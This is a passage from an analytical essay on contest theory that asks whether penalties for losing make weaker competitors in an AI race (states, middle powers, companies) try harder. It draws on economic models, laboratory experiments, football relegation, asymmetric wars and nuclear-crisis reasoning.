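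Moldovanu and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about penalties. When competitors in their model can opt out, there is always a penalty that raises total effort, because it works like an entry fee that excludes the weak. In their example with two competitors and evenly spread abilities, the best penalty is about 16 per cent of the prize. It keeps out the weakest 16 per cent, and by their formula total effort rises by about 8 per cent. By the same formula, a penalty above roughly a third of the prize reduces total effort compared with no penalty.

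The two papers reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about how weak the weakest competitor can be. Moldovanu and colleagues allow abilities as low as zero, so the first competitors to drop out were contributing almost nothing. Thomas and Wang assume that even the weakest competitor has some minimum ability, so a meaningful amount of effort is lost when that competitor drops out. Their assumption seems closer to AI races, where any remaining competitor probably has considerable ability.

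Raising the penalty for losing can increase total effort without making weak competitors try. In *Prize and Punishment* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2013), an organiser fines the losers and adds the money to the winner's prize, but only if at least one competitor's ability is above a threshold. Otherwise, everyone shares the original prize equally. The chance of that share keeps weak competitors from leaving, although they make no effort. With two competitors and a fine equal to the original prize, anyone in the bottom two-thirds of abilities makes no effort. With a fine ten times the prize, the bottom 95 per cent make none. As the fine grows without limit, total effort approaches what the organiser would get if every competitor had the highest possible ability, and almost all of it comes from a shrinking group at the top.

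These fines require competitors who can pay them and an organiser who passes them on to the winner, whereas bankruptcy or conquest usually destroys some of what the loser had. *Optimal Contests with Negative Prizes* considers fines limited by what contestants can afford. There too, the weak take part because everyone gets a prize if nobody meets a minimum standard, but an AI race has no such prize.

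In most of these models, a competitor loses nothing by staying out. Thomas and Wang note that if staying out did carry a loss, as it would for students who found it hard to switch to another course, an organiser could impose some penalty without driving anyone away. A state that expects the winner to dominate it anyway could lose a great deal by staying out, so results about voluntary entry are of little use in predicting its choice.

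### When the chance of winning is too small

In the lottery contest, the laggard always makes some effort because even a small effort gives it some chance of winning. But a serious attempt to build the most advanced AI requires data centres and a skilled workforce before it has any chance of success. Suppose a country could raise its chance of winning from zero to one in a thousand by spending $200 billion. The spending would be worthwhile only if the stake exceeded $200 trillion, which is more than the world produces in a year.

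Competing is even harder to justify if the laggard has to keep spending to preserve its chance of winning. In a lottery contest, a laggard with a 1 per cent chance spends 99 per cent of what that chance is worth on the effort needed to keep it. Its expected gain is therefore the stake times the square of its chance, so the stake must be more than ten thousand times the fixed cost of entry to make competing worthwhile. With a 10 per cent chance, the stake must be more than a hundred times that cost.

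The all-pay auction is even harsher on the laggard, because a laggard with the smaller reach gains nothing on average by competing. If the leader can see whether the laggard has entered before choosing its own effort, any fixed cost of entry keeps the laggard out.

In a lottery contest, a large enough stake makes a fixed entry cost worth paying, but entering can also bring losses that grow with the stake. *Temporary exclusion in repeated contests* (2024) studies organisers who discourage weak applicants by temporarily barring some entrants from later rounds. When prizes are larger, barred entrants miss out on more, so weak applicants stay out however high the prizes are. Without exclusion, more of them apply as the prizes grow, until everyone does.

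Even a state that would spend any sum for a tiny chance of survival has to decide where its money would improve that chance most. Forethought, a research organisation, advises middle powers against developing their own frontier AI because catching up with the United States seems very hard. It suggests investing in factories, robots and semiconductors, which powerful AI would need, and maintaining the ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack. A government that takes this advice may fear defeat as much as one that joins the race.

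### What to ask of a real case

Four questions help to predict whether a penalty will make a particular laggard compete:

- Is the penalty unavoidable? A search company may lose its customers to a rival's AI whether or not it builds its own. A start-up that would have to risk everything on one model can usually choose a smaller market.
- Does it fall harder on the laggard? The laggard's fear matters only in comparison with what the leader would lose, which outsiders often overlook.
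- Can the laggard convert fear into resources? A government can tax its citizens, but a failing company needs lenders who expect it to recover. Building a chip factory may also take longer than the race lasts.
- Does it still have a chance? A second-placed competitor may be one breakthrough away from the lead, while a tenth-placed one could double its spending and remain tenth.

A weaker competitor may still try harder when both sides face the same penalty. But if the answer to any of the other questions is no, that can be enough to keep it out of the race, however much it fears losing.

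## What changes when the loss depends on who wins?

The penalties so far have been the same whoever wins. With only two competitors they have to be, since each can lose only to the other. With three or more, a loser may mind one rival's win much more than another's. Boosey and Brown give an example from baseball in *Network Contest Games*. The Boston Red Sox might be much happier to see a star player sign with the San Diego Padres, who play in the other league, than with the New York Yankees, who play in Boston's division.

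An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no say in the decision that caused it. In a contest or auction, an externality is identity-dependent if its size depends on who wins. A penalty for losing that varies with the winner is one example, and it can leave a frightened competitor with little reason to try.

### Paying to keep a weapon from someone else

*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) starts from the case of Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for these old weapons but feared that another country might buy them, so both paid Ukraine to give them up. In 1994 Ukraine received $350 million in American economic aid and another $350 million towards dismantling the weapons, while Russia reportedly cancelled debts of about $900 million.

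Suppose a seller has a weapon that is worth 5 to one state, Carthage, and nothing to two others, Athens and Byzantium. If Carthage gets it, Athens will be 8 worse off and Byzantium 4. The seller does best to keep the weapon and collect 8 from Athens and 4 from Byzantium, by threatening to sell to Carthage if either refuses to pay. That brings in 12, while Carthage would have paid at most 5. Jehiel and colleagues prove that a seller who knows everyone's values should keep the item whenever any sale would harm the other buyers more than it benefited the one who bought, and should charge each buyer the amount it would lose from the sale it fears most.

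Athens pays because ignoring the sale would not spare it the harm; as Jehiel and colleagues put it, buyers cannot "escape to the moon". Athens would prefer Byzantium to pay for both of them, but the seller prevents this by committing to sell if either refuses. A contest usually has no seller to make such a threat, so a state that dreads a rival's victory may be able to leave someone else to prevent it.

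### A separate reach for each rival

In *Extremism Drives Out Moderation*, Klose and Kovenock (2012) apply the idea to the all-pay auction. Each competitor has a separate reach towards each rival, which is the most effort it would make to win for certain rather than lose to that rival for certain. In their main model, effort costs everyone the same, and each competitor's reach towards a rival equals that rival's reach towards it.

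Suppose two hostile powers each have a reach of 15 units towards the other, and a third state has a reach of only 10 towards either of them. In the only equilibrium, the third state makes no effort and the two powers each choose an effort at random between 0 and 15 units, averaging 7.5. The third state stays out because it would have to beat both powers at once. With 7.5 units of effort, it would beat each of them half the time but both together only a quarter of the time, which is too rarely to justify that effort for a stake of 10. This remains an equilibrium however many such states there are. In a lottery contest with the same stakes, the third state would compete and win a fifth of the time.

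In the ordinary all-pay auction, too, a third competitor with a smaller reach stays out. *The all-pay auction with complete information and identity-dependent externalities* (Klose and Kovenock, 2015) shows that small externalities that depend on who wins leave this pattern intact, and gives the exact condition under which only two competitors stay active. When the two active competitors have equal reaches, the third stays out if its average reach towards them is no greater than their reach towards each other.

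Other standard predictions also fail when externalities are larger. Siegel's formula calculates each competitor's expected payoff from a single reach, so it can't be applied when a competitor's reach differs from rival to rival. A contest may have several equilibria with different expected payoffs, and two identical competitors may have different expected payoffs in the same equilibrium.

### Two rivals and an ally

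North and South are rivals, and East is North's ally. Each unit of effort lowers a competitor's payoff by 1, and winning raises it by 10. If South wins, North and East each suffer a penalty of 10. If North or East wins, South suffers the same penalty, while the winner's ally gets neither a prize nor a penalty.

East's stake depends on who would win if East didn't. Winning is worth 10 to East if North would otherwise win, and 20 if South would. If the two are equally likely, East's stake is 15. East's stake therefore falls as North's chances improve, even though East dreads a Southern victory as much as before.

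In an all-pay auction, one equilibrium has East making no effort while North and South each choose an effort at random between 0 and 20 units. North and South each win half the time. East would need 20 units of effort to be sure of beating them both, but its stake is only 15, and smaller efforts would gain even less per unit. North and East have identical effort costs and preferences, but North's expected payoff is −10 and East's is −5. East has the same even chance as North of avoiding a Southern victory, without making any effort.

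North would like to change places with East, and in a second equilibrium it does. In a third, both allies sometimes compete, and all three states expect about −6.9. So knowing everyone's costs and fears isn't enough to predict how hard East will try, because that also depends on East's guess about what its ally will do.

In a lottery contest, both allies make some effort, but each relies partly on the other. The table shows what happens as the penalty for losing to the other side grows.

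| Penalty if the other side wins | Effort by each ally | Effort by South | South wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 2.2 | 33% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 43% |
| 30 | 5.7 | 10.0 | 47% |

An equal penalty left the odds unchanged in a contest between two competitors with unequal costs, but here it favours South. The penalty makes North and East care more about which side wins, but each escapes it whether it or its ally wins, while South escapes it only by winning. With a penalty of 30, South's chance of winning would fall from 47 to 36 per cent if North and East chose their efforts together to maximise their combined payoff.

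The penalty still makes East try harder than it would with no penalty. Sela and Yeshayahu (2022), in *Contests with identity-dependent externalities*, find a similar pattern in lottery contests with two types of player and an unavoidable loss. A worse loss can draw the player who faces it into the contest and never drives that player out, but it can drive out players of the other type.

East might instead give up on winning and contribute to North's effort. With a penalty of 10, North's victory over South is worth 20 to North but only 10 to East. North will already have added effort until one more unit is worth exactly what it costs, which is 1. The same unit is worth only half that to East. If East contributed a unit anyway, North would make one less itself, so East would save North money without improving the odds.

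### Free riding in the laboratory

Boosey and Brown's *Contests with network-based externalities* tested such predictions on 330 students at Florida State University. In each round, each member of a group of six received 800 tokens and could invest any amount in a lottery contest for a prize of 500 tokens. A diagram showed which members were linked. Depending on the stage of the experiment, anyone linked to the winner lost 400 tokens, gained 400 or was unaffected. In some groups everyone was linked to everyone else. In others the links formed a circle, or a star in which one central player was linked to the other five and there were no other links.

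The table gives average investment in tokens after an opening practice stage, with the equilibrium prediction in brackets.

| Position | Links bring a loss of 400 | Links have no effect | Links bring a gain of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All linked | 180 (125) | 123 (69) | 54 (14) |
| Circle | 169 (92) | 115 (69) | 103 (47) |
| Centre of star | 256 (207) | 161 (69) | 72 (0) |
| Edge of star | 179 (74) | 143 (69) | 126 (80) |

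The clearest case is the player at the centre of the star. When links brought a loss, the central player was hurt if anyone else won, and invested 256 tokens on average. When links brought a gain, the central player received 400 tokens if anyone else won, and average investment fell to 72. Central players did free-ride, but less than a purely self-interested player, who in theory would have invested nothing. People usually invest too much in contest experiments, partly because they enjoy winning, and about 22 per cent of these students put tokens into a final contest with no prize.

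Players in the circle had more trouble deciding who should free-ride. When links brought a gain, one equilibrium had three non-adjacent players investing while the three between them stayed out. The three highest investors fitted this pattern in only 18 of 165 rounds, or 49 if ties for third place count. Two of the twenty possible trios fit the pattern, so the lower figure is about what chance would produce. Equal allies may therefore struggle to settle who should do the work, and could end up with too much effort or too little.

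The size of the loss seems to have mattered more than how many people could inflict it. When links brought a loss, players linked to all five others should have invested about a third more than players in the circle, who had two neighbours each, but the actual difference was small and not statistically significant. The experiment gave everyone the same costs and kept the loss below the value of the prize, so it is better evidence about free riding than about a weak competitor facing ruin.

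Other experiments suggest that overinvestment depends on how a rival's victory affects the losers. *Identity-dependent externalities can mitigate overbidding in Tullock contests* (Kovenock, Song and Trevisan, 2026) compared two three-player lottery contests with the same predicted bids. Players with high stakes bid more than predicted in the ordinary version, but close to the prediction when their losses depended on who won. Klose's *All-pay auctions with identity-dependent externalities* found that, in a three-player all-pay auction, experienced players' average bids were very close to the prediction when a rival's victory benefited them and well above it when a rival's victory caused them a loss.

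### Middle powers between the United States and China

For Britain, India or France, losing the AI race to America would be different from losing it to China, whereas the enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model is the same towards every rival. A middle power has reason to run its own race if winning would leave it much better off than a victory by the superpower it prefers. It has more reason to help that superpower the worse the other's victory would be by comparison. For most middle powers, the difference between the two superpowers' victories probably matters more than the benefit of winning themselves, because their own chance of winning is so small.

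Suppose a close American ally puts the harm from an American victory at 5 and from a Chinese victory at 50. If it thinks China has a 60 per cent chance of winning and the United States 40 per cent, its expected loss is 32. If China's chance falls to 20 per cent, the expected loss falls to 14. A growing American lead therefore weakens this ally's motive for building its own frontier AI, even though it still fears a Chinese victory as much as before. For a non-aligned government that puts the two losses at 40 and 50, the same shift lowers the expected loss only from 46 to 42, so an American lead does little to reassure it.

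The ally has far more to gain from an American victory, but it may still do little to help. Like East, it can expect its partner to race anyway, and any money it contributed might only replace American money. Its help would make more difference if it supplied something the United States couldn't easily buy elsewhere, such as specialised equipment or a site with spare electricity. The non-aligned government has little reason to help either side. It would do better to spend on protecting itself from both, or on an agreement among middle powers to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

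Placing real countries between these two cases is partly guesswork. Britain's nuclear submarines carry American-built missiles, and its government is used to relying on the United States for security, so it probably resembles the close ally. France is also an American ally but has long insisted on having its own nuclear force, which suggests that it is less willing to trust a dominant America. India has a disputed border with China and no defence treaty with the United States. It may fear a Chinese victory at least as much as Britain does, without being confident that an American victory would be safe. An American election could change any of these views.

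Some middle powers could also find themselves in Ukraine's position, with something to sell that one superpower wants to keep from the other. Jehiel and colleagues mention that China agreed not to sell certain missiles to Arab countries, and in return the United States agreed to lift an embargo on satellite exports to China. A country with cheap energy or advanced chipmaking equipment might likewise ask the United States to pay it not to sell to China. The price would depend on whether the country could plausibly sell to China, so a loyal ally might get less than a country willing to deal with either side.

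## How do people and teams behave when losing is punished?

Contest models assume that competitors work out their best level of effort and stick to it, but people in laboratory contests often don't. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024) report in *Experimental Research on Contests* that people commonly overspend, and that spending varies more from person to person than the models predict. A penalty for losing might therefore have effects that the models don't predict.

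### A prize for the best or a penalty for the worst

Dutcher, Balafoutas and colleagues (2015), in *Strive to be First or Avoid Being Last*, had 216 students in Innsbruck compete for twenty rounds in groups of three or six. Each student chose a level of effort, and higher effort cost more. A computer added a random number between −44 and 44 to each choice, and the totals decided the ranking. Some groups had a prize for coming first, some a penalty for coming last, and some both, which made six treatments across the two group sizes. For each group size, the total prize money was the same in all three versions, and in theory everyone should have chosen about 73 units of effort.

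The table covers the groups of six. The fifth column gives what a student would earn by making no effort while the other five each made 73 units. A student who also made 73 units would expect to earn about 60 in every version.

| Version | Payment for first place | Payment for the middle four | Payment for last place | Earnings with no effort | Average effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top prize only | 147 | 59 | 59 | 59 | about 49 |
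| Penalty for last place only | 88 | 88 | 0 | 5 | 61 |
| Both | 117 | 73 | 29 | 32 | about 70 |

Giving up leaves a student about 1 point worse off when there is only a top prize, but 55 points worse off when last place is penalized. In the top-prize groups, many students made almost no effort, while many others made between 81 and 90 units of effort. In the penalty groups, very low and very high efforts were rare, and most students were close to the average.

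In groups of three, the penalty drew about 8 units more effort than the top prize, and combining the two drew about 10 more. In the groups of six with both a prize and a penalty, students who had just come last raised their effort by about 16 units compared with those who had finished in the middle.

An AI race that ruined every company except the winner would resemble the top-prize version, in which students gave up most often. With only two competitors, whoever fails to win also comes last, so the comparison is more useful for a race among many companies than for one between the United States and China.

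### Weaker players and players who have fallen behind

Nobody seems to have tested how penalties for losing affect competitors of unequal ability, the case that matters most for AI races. The 2024 survey by Chowdhury and colleagues mentions no such experiment. Dutcher and colleagues gave every student in their experiment the same costs, and the Florida State experiment on externalities also used equal costs. Dutcher and colleagues suspect that weaker players would respond more to the threat of last place and stronger players more to the top prize, but they call this speculation.

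In *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, each person played half the rounds for a given prize at the higher ability level and half at the lower. Adding a penalty for losing to some of those rounds would be a fairly simple way to test how the same people react to it when they are stronger and when they are weaker.

The closest existing evidence concerns players who are behind on score. Gelder (2014) added a losing penalty to a model of a multi-stage race and found that the player who is behind makes a last stand instead of giving up. Players in the model value later gains and losses less than immediate ones, so delaying defeat benefits them even if they still lose.

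Suppose two equally able companies compete in a best-of-three series of all-pay auctions. The overall loser pays a penalty of 100, and a loss that comes one round later counts for 10 per cent less. A company that has lost the first auction will pay 100 now if it also loses the second. If it wins the second, the series is tied, and its expected payoff from the third is the same as if it made no effort and lost, which is −100 a round later, or −90 in present terms. Winning the second auction is therefore worth 10. With no penalty, winning it would be worth nothing, and the company would give up.

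Gelder finds that neck-and-neck races are common when the penalty is large compared with the prize. Gelder and Kovenock tested the idea in the laboratory in *Dynamic Behavior and Player Types in Majoritarian Multi-Battle Contests* (2016). Theory predicted last stands when there was a penalty and surrender when there wasn't, but the most common behaviour was escalation. Last stands and surrenders also occurred, and their frequency varied with how much the penalty mattered.

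A penalty for losing probably keeps some players fighting after they fall behind. But a player who has lost a few early battles may be just as capable as the opponent of winning the next one, whereas a state that pays twice as much for computing power starts every battle at a disadvantage.

### When the worst performer has to leave

Experimenters can imitate ruin by ending a participant's chance to earn more money. *Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests* (Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues, 2026) did this with 336 students at two Californian universities. In each round, groups of four divided a prize of 100 in proportion to what each student had invested from a budget of 100. After each round, there was a one-in-ten chance that one of the four would be replaced by a newcomer. In half the sessions, the lowest earner in that round left. In the other half, the computer randomly chose who left.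 Because people left at the same rate in both, the comparison isolates the effect of making survival depend on performance.

A student who cares only about earnings should invest 18.75 if the others do the same. A student who wants to survive should invest 25, because going above 18.75 slightly lowers the student's own earnings but lowers everyone else's by more. The threat of removal should therefore have raised investment, but once three people had left, investment averaged 25.0 when the lowest earner had to leave and 27.7 when departures were random. Investment also varied much less under the threat, with a standard deviation of 10.9 compared with 19.0.

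Students who did not face elimination tended to overspend, while many of those who did settled near the level that was best for survival. A few experienced players then survived most of the removals at the expense of newcomers. Fear of elimination seems to make people careful rather than desperate when a moderate effort will keep them safe. In this game, a student who invested 25 could never earn less than the average of the other three, but a competitor who is behind in an AI race usually has no such safe choice.

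The stakes were also small, since no student could lose money and average pay was about $25. Experiments like these can show which rules make people give up, persist or settle on a safe strategy, but not how hard people would try if losing meant ruin. Because the students' budgets were fixed, the experiments also can't show how much a frightened government could add to its budget.

### Loss aversion

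Loss aversion is the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. *The psychology of prizes* (Ryvkin and Wu, 2024) cites a review of more than a hundred experimental studies in which losses counted for about twice as much as gains on average. Whether loss-averse competitors fight harder to avoid a penalty depends on what they compare the result with.

In Ryvkin and Wu's model, people compare their result with the other results they could have had. Suppose some competitors receive a high payment and the rest receive d less. A competitor with probability P of the high payment values that chance at d × [P − θP(1 − P)], where θ is the strength of loss aversion. The θ term is the expected disappointment, which is greatest when P is one half because the result is then most uncertain.

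Effort raises P, a competitor's chance of receiving the high payment. Raising P increases expected disappointment when P is below one half and reduces it when P is above one half, so loss aversion makes effort less attractive in the first case and more attractive in the second. Suppose there are ten identical competitors and θ, the weight they put on disappointment, is 0.5. If only the best receives the high payment, each has a 10 per cent chance of it, and loss aversion reduces the benefit of an extra unit of effort by 40 per cent. If everyone but the worst receives it, loss aversion increases that benefit by 40 per cent. Ryvkin and Wu prove more generally that loss aversion lowers effort when fewer than half of the competitors receive a prize, and raises it when more than half share an equal top prize.

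With two identical competitors, P is one half and loss aversion makes no difference. Ryvkin and Wu do not model unequal competitors, but their formula suggests that loss aversion would discourage a laggard further. With the same θ, each percentage point of probability is worth a quarter less to a laggard with a 25 per cent chance of winning, and a quarter more to a leader with a 75 per cent chance.

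*Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion* (Ryvkin and Wu, 2026) examines which payments guarantee an organiser the most effort when competitors can stay out and the organiser knows little about the cost of effort. The best scheme pays everyone the same except whoever comes last. If loss aversion is moderate, last place should earn nothing. If it is strong, with θ above 1, the organiser should reduce the penalty for coming last, though some people will still stay out. For example, when θ is 1.5, a 20 per cent chance of the high payment instead of the low one is worth 0.2 − 1.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = −0.04 times the gap between them. A competitor would therefore prefer to be certain of the low payment, even if the chance of the high one required no effort.

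This is believable for an academic deciding whether to try for a teaching award, Ryvkin and Wu's example, but hard to believe of a government facing conquest, which would surely accept a free one-in-five chance of escape. Such a government is more likely to compare defeat with the independence it has now. If losses from that starting point count double, a prize of 10 and a penalty of 10 make a stake of 30 instead of 20, so loss aversion works like a harsher penalty.

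The evidence doesn't settle which comparison people make. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee cite research in which people defended more spontaneously than they attacked, and succeeded more often when defending, which suggests people fight hard for what they already have. But Dutcher and colleagues measured each student's loss aversion in a separate task, and it did not reliably predict effort in the tournament.

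### Relegation in football

In many football leagues, the lowest-placed clubs each season are relegated to a lower division, where they usually earn much less. Relegation is a real example of a large penalty that competitors can't avoid by refusing to compete, since a club that did so would finish last. However, it falls only on the worst performers, not on everyone who fails to win the league.

*How League Structure Shapes Behaviour* (Tena, 2025) measures the effect of relegation by studying rule changes, which apply to every club whatever its results. Comparing threatened clubs with safe ones is a poor way to measure this effect, because clubs are usually in danger as a result of playing badly. Mexico's top league suspended relegation in 2020, and South Korea's introduced it in 2013. Tena compares matches in Mexico with similar ones in Brazil, and matches in South Korea with similar ones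 in Japan.

After Mexican football suspended relegation, the average goal difference in its matches rose by about one, and attendance fell by around 40 per cent relative to Brazil. Matches in South Korea became closer after its league introduced relegation. Tena's model predicts this pattern if weaker clubs have more influence than stronger ones over whether they are relegated, because the threat then raises the weaker clubs' effort most.

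Tena also finds that replacing the head coach helped less in Mexico after the change and more in South Korea. Because a team that sacks its coach after a run of bad luck will probably improve anyway, Tena compares teams that replaced their coach with teams that kept theirs after falling short of betting-market forecasts by a similar amount.

These results fit the idea that an unavoidable penalty makes weak competitors try harder, but they don't measure effort directly. Matches could also become closer if strong clubs relaxed. Mexico suspended relegation to help clubs through the pandemic's financial difficulties, which may have hurt weak clubs most. The South Korean change came years before the pandemic and had the opposite effect, so the pandemic is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

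Results at the end of a season are harder to interpret, because a club facing relegation may play an opponent with nothing at stake. *Are teams in corrupt countries more likely to win a crucial last league game?* (Riley, 2016) describes research by Elaad, Kantor and Krumer on final-day matches between 2001 and 2013. Clubs fighting relegation got the result they needed more often in more corrupt countries, which suggests that some opponents let them win. They succeeded well under half the time in Switzerland, but more than three-quarters of the time in Russia.

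Researchers can reduce this problem by controlling for both teams' quality and identifying matches where only one side has something at stake. They can also study managers' decisions before kick-off, which, unlike the final score, don't depend on how hard the opponent tries in the match. Rohde and Breuer, in *Financial Incentives and Strategic Behavior in European Professional Football*, use the value of the starting squad to examine whether managers hold back their best players when little money depends on the match.

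Even when a club cannot avoid relegation, some of its players may be able to avoid it by moving elsewhere. *The Strongest Link in a Weak Team* (Müller, 2016) therefore distinguishes between players in relegated German clubs who had other options and those who did not. A company losing an AI race could have a similar problem if its best researchers can join the winner.

Relegation is also much less serious than the end of a state or company. Brachert (2021), *Regional Effects of Professional Sports Franchises*, uses the relegation rules of four European leagues to estimate the harm to the surrounding region, and finds small job losses but no effect on total economic output. The club usually survives and can win promotion later. Unlike a state about to lose its independence, it may even have reason to stop spending on a hopeless season and save the money for the next one.

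## Does the weaker side usually have more at stake?

In the contest formulas, a penalty on the laggard alone can make up for its higher costs, but an equal penalty on both sides does not change its chances of winning. Whether penalties help weaker competitors therefore depends largely on whether those competitors usually have more to lose. Some political scientists and biologists have argued that they do. If so, discouragement should be less common in wars and arms races than the basic models predict, because the weakness that discourages a competitor would also give it a stronger reason to fight.

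### Total war for one side, limited war for the other

In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, Mack (1975) tried to explain some surprising defeats. France had controlled Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of 15,000, but it conceded defeat there in 1954 even though it had nearly 200,000 troops in the field. The United States then sent half a million troops to Vietnam and also had to withdraw.

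Mack argues that the small country has more at stake because only the big power can invade the other. The war is therefore "total" for the small side, whose independence depends on it, and "limited" for the big one, which will survive whatever happens. People under occupation tend to put aside their quarrels and accept heavy losses. In the big country, the war competes for money and attention with voters' and officials' other priorities. Even at the height of the fighting in Vietnam, American troops there were only about a quarter of one per cent of the US population. As casualties and taxes rise, politicians quarrel over whether the war is worth it, and the government eventually abandons it even though the army has not been defeated. French troops destroyed the rebel organisation in the Battle of Algiers, yet France gave up Algeria within four years.

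This process takes time, so the weaker side has to avoid a quick defeat. It also has to believe that resistance could work. Mack notes that most people in occupied Europe during the Second World War thought surrender was the better option until the war turned against Germany. Communists often led the resistance, because for them surrender meant death. They faced an unavoidable penalty, while many other people could hope to escape the worst of it by not resisting.

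Mack also describes cases in which members of the stronger side had a lot to lose. European settlers in Algeria and Rhodesia stood to lose their whole position if the local majority took power, and they fought to keep it even when the government in Paris or London was ready to leave. The Soviet Union had overwhelming force in Hungary in 1956 and in Czechoslovakia in 1968. Neither country could have invaded it, but Soviet leaders feared that demands for independence would spread to their other satellites and then to the Soviet Union itself, so they crushed both movements quickly.

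In the wars that Mack set out to explain, the weaker side had more at stake mainly because the fighting took place in its own country and the stronger side could withdraw. A laggard in an AI race doesn't necessarily have more at stake than the leader. If each of two governments believes that the other's AI could subjugate it, neither will think it can safely drop out. Such a race would be closer to the two world wars, which Mack describes as total for both sides.

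### Do stronger states care less?

*How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) accepts that a divided public can force a strong state to withdraw, but argues that a state's strength is a poor guide to how much it cares about a war. Strong states often persuade themselves that distant wars are vital. Before the South African War of 1899–1902, British leaders reasoned that the empire depended on India, that India depended on the sea route round the Cape, and that holding the Cape meant resisting two tiny republics inland. Similar reasoning helped lead the United States into Vietnam.

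Governments can also influence how much the public thinks is at stake. *Will to Fight* (McNerney, Connable and colleagues, 2018) cites research showing that Americans have tolerated more casualties when they thought vital interests were involved. It adds that a democracy may make a war appear to threaten its survival when less is at stake.

In a later book with the same title as his article, Arreguín-Toft counts 200 wars between 1800 and 2003 in which one side was at least ten times as strong as the other, measured by population multiplied by the size of the armed forces. The stronger side won 71.5 per cent of them. If the weaker sides had more at stake, it usually wasn't enough to overcome so large a disadvantage. The stronger side's success rate also fell steeply over the two centuries, which is a problem for Mack's argument. If weakness by itself produced high stakes, wars between equally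 mismatched opponents should have had similar results in 1820 and 1970.

Arreguín-Toft himself attributes the outcomes to strategy. A direct approach targets the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect approach, such as guerrilla warfare or bombing civilians, targets their will to fight. In the 2001 article, the stronger side won 76 per cent of wars in which both sides used the same approach, but the weaker side won 63 per cent of those in which the approaches differed. Wars with different approaches became more common. They also lasted longer, nearly five years on average compared with less than three, which gave the stronger side's public time to lose patience.

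The table shows how often the stronger side won in each period and how often it would have won if those two success rates had never changed.

| Period | Wars with different approaches | Stronger side's expected wins | Stronger side's actual wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 5.9% | 74% | 88.2% |
| 1850–1899 | 10.1% | 72% | 79.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 16.1% | 70% | 65.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 22.2% | 67% | 48.8% |

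The change in strategies accounts for only about six percentage points of a fall of nearly forty. Something else must have changed too, and stakes may be part of it. Arreguín-Toft mentions the theory that after the Second World War more people came to see self-rule as urgent and worth risking death for. That would have raised the weaker side's stake without making that side any weaker.

Arreguín-Toft's definitions of strategies also build in, to some extent, the link between strategy and defeat. He counts a bombing campaign as indirect if it went on killing civilians after damage reports had cast serious doubt on whether it was working. A campaign that killed as many civilians by accident but seemed to be succeeding would not meet that test.

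Sullivan (2007), in *War Aims and War Outcomes*, looks instead at what the strong state wants. A strong state can achieve some aims by force alone, such as seizing territory or removing a government, but other aims require the enemy to change its behaviour. Studying wars and interventions by major powers since 1945, Sullivan finds that military strength matters most when force alone can achieve the aim, and that willingness to endure losses matters most when the enemy has to comply. In 1991, the American-led coalition could drive Iraqi troops out of Kuwait whatever Iraq's leaders wanted. The bombing of North Vietnam could succeed only if its leaders decided to stop supporting the war in the South. Strong states are also more likely to misjudge wars that depend on the enemy's compliance, because they know their own firepower better than they know how much an enemy will endure.

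A competitor can win a technology race without the loser's consent. Sullivan's finding therefore suggests that a determined but poorly equipped laggard would do worse in an AI race than North Vietnam did in its war. Its determination would probably matter more after the race, if the winner tried to make it obey.

### Rabbits and desperadoes

The biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs made a similar argument about evolution in *Arms Races Between and Within Species* (1979). Their life-dinner principle is named after the moral of Aesop's fable about a hare and a hound. In their version, the rabbit outruns the fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. A fox can lose many chases and still raise cubs, but a rabbit that loses one will never breed again. Natural selection therefore acts more strongly on the rabbit's ability to escape than on the fox's ability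 to catch it.

Sometimes the attacker has more to lose than its victim. A cuckoo lays its eggs in other birds' nests, and if the host throws out the egg, the young cuckoo dies. Every ancestor of a living cuckoo fooled its hosts. Many host birds never meet a cuckoo, and those that raise one by mistake may breed successfully the following year, so the cuckoo is under more pressure than the host.

The life-dinner principle works over many generations, and no individual rabbit has to decide to try harder. Alan Grafen's desperado effect, from a 1987 paper on animal contests, concerns what an individual should do. Intruders usually retreat from an animal that already owns a territory, and biologists had explained this as a convention that spares both a damaging fight. Grafen pointed out that an intruder that always retreats may never get a territory, and so may never breed. Such an animal has nothing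 to lose by fighting, even against a stronger opponent.

Suppose an intruder has a 10 per cent chance of winning a territory worth ten offspring, and dies if it loses. Fighting then yields one offspring on average. The intruder should leave if it could expect two offspring by waiting for an empty territory, but attack if it could expect none, even though its chance of winning is the same in both cases.

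A competitor therefore becomes a desperado when it lacks alternatives, and weaker competitors don't always lack them. A small young male may have several seasons left in which to grow, while a stronger old male may be in his last. A company far behind in AI may likewise prefer to wait if it expects it can copy the leader cheaply in a year or two. It resembles Grafen's intruder only if it believes that losing now would leave it with no future.

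### Nuclear crises

Political scientists define "resolve" as the willingness to accept losses and risks rather than give way. The balance of resolve is how two opponents compare in that willingness. In a crisis between nuclear powers, neither side can sensibly start a nuclear war on purpose, but each can make one more likely in the hope that the other will back down first. The side willing to run the greater risk should win.

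Let v be the value of winning the crisis, L the loss from backing down and D the loss from a nuclear war. If a state stands firm and faces a probability p of war, and wins if there is no war, its expected value is (1 − p)v − pD. If it backs down, it gets −L. The most risk it would accept is therefore (v + L)/(v + D), which is 20 per cent if v and L are both 10 and D is 90. Like reach, this limit rises with the stake, v + L, and falls as the harm from competing grows.

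A larger arsenal might destroy some of the enemy's missiles before launch and so reduce the damage from a war. If it lowered D from 90 to 40, the limit would double to 40 per cent. But an opponent that still faced a D of 90 would accept the same risk if it would lose 30 instead of 10 by backing down. In principle, a state with fewer weapons can accept as much risk as a better-armed one if it has more to lose by backing down.

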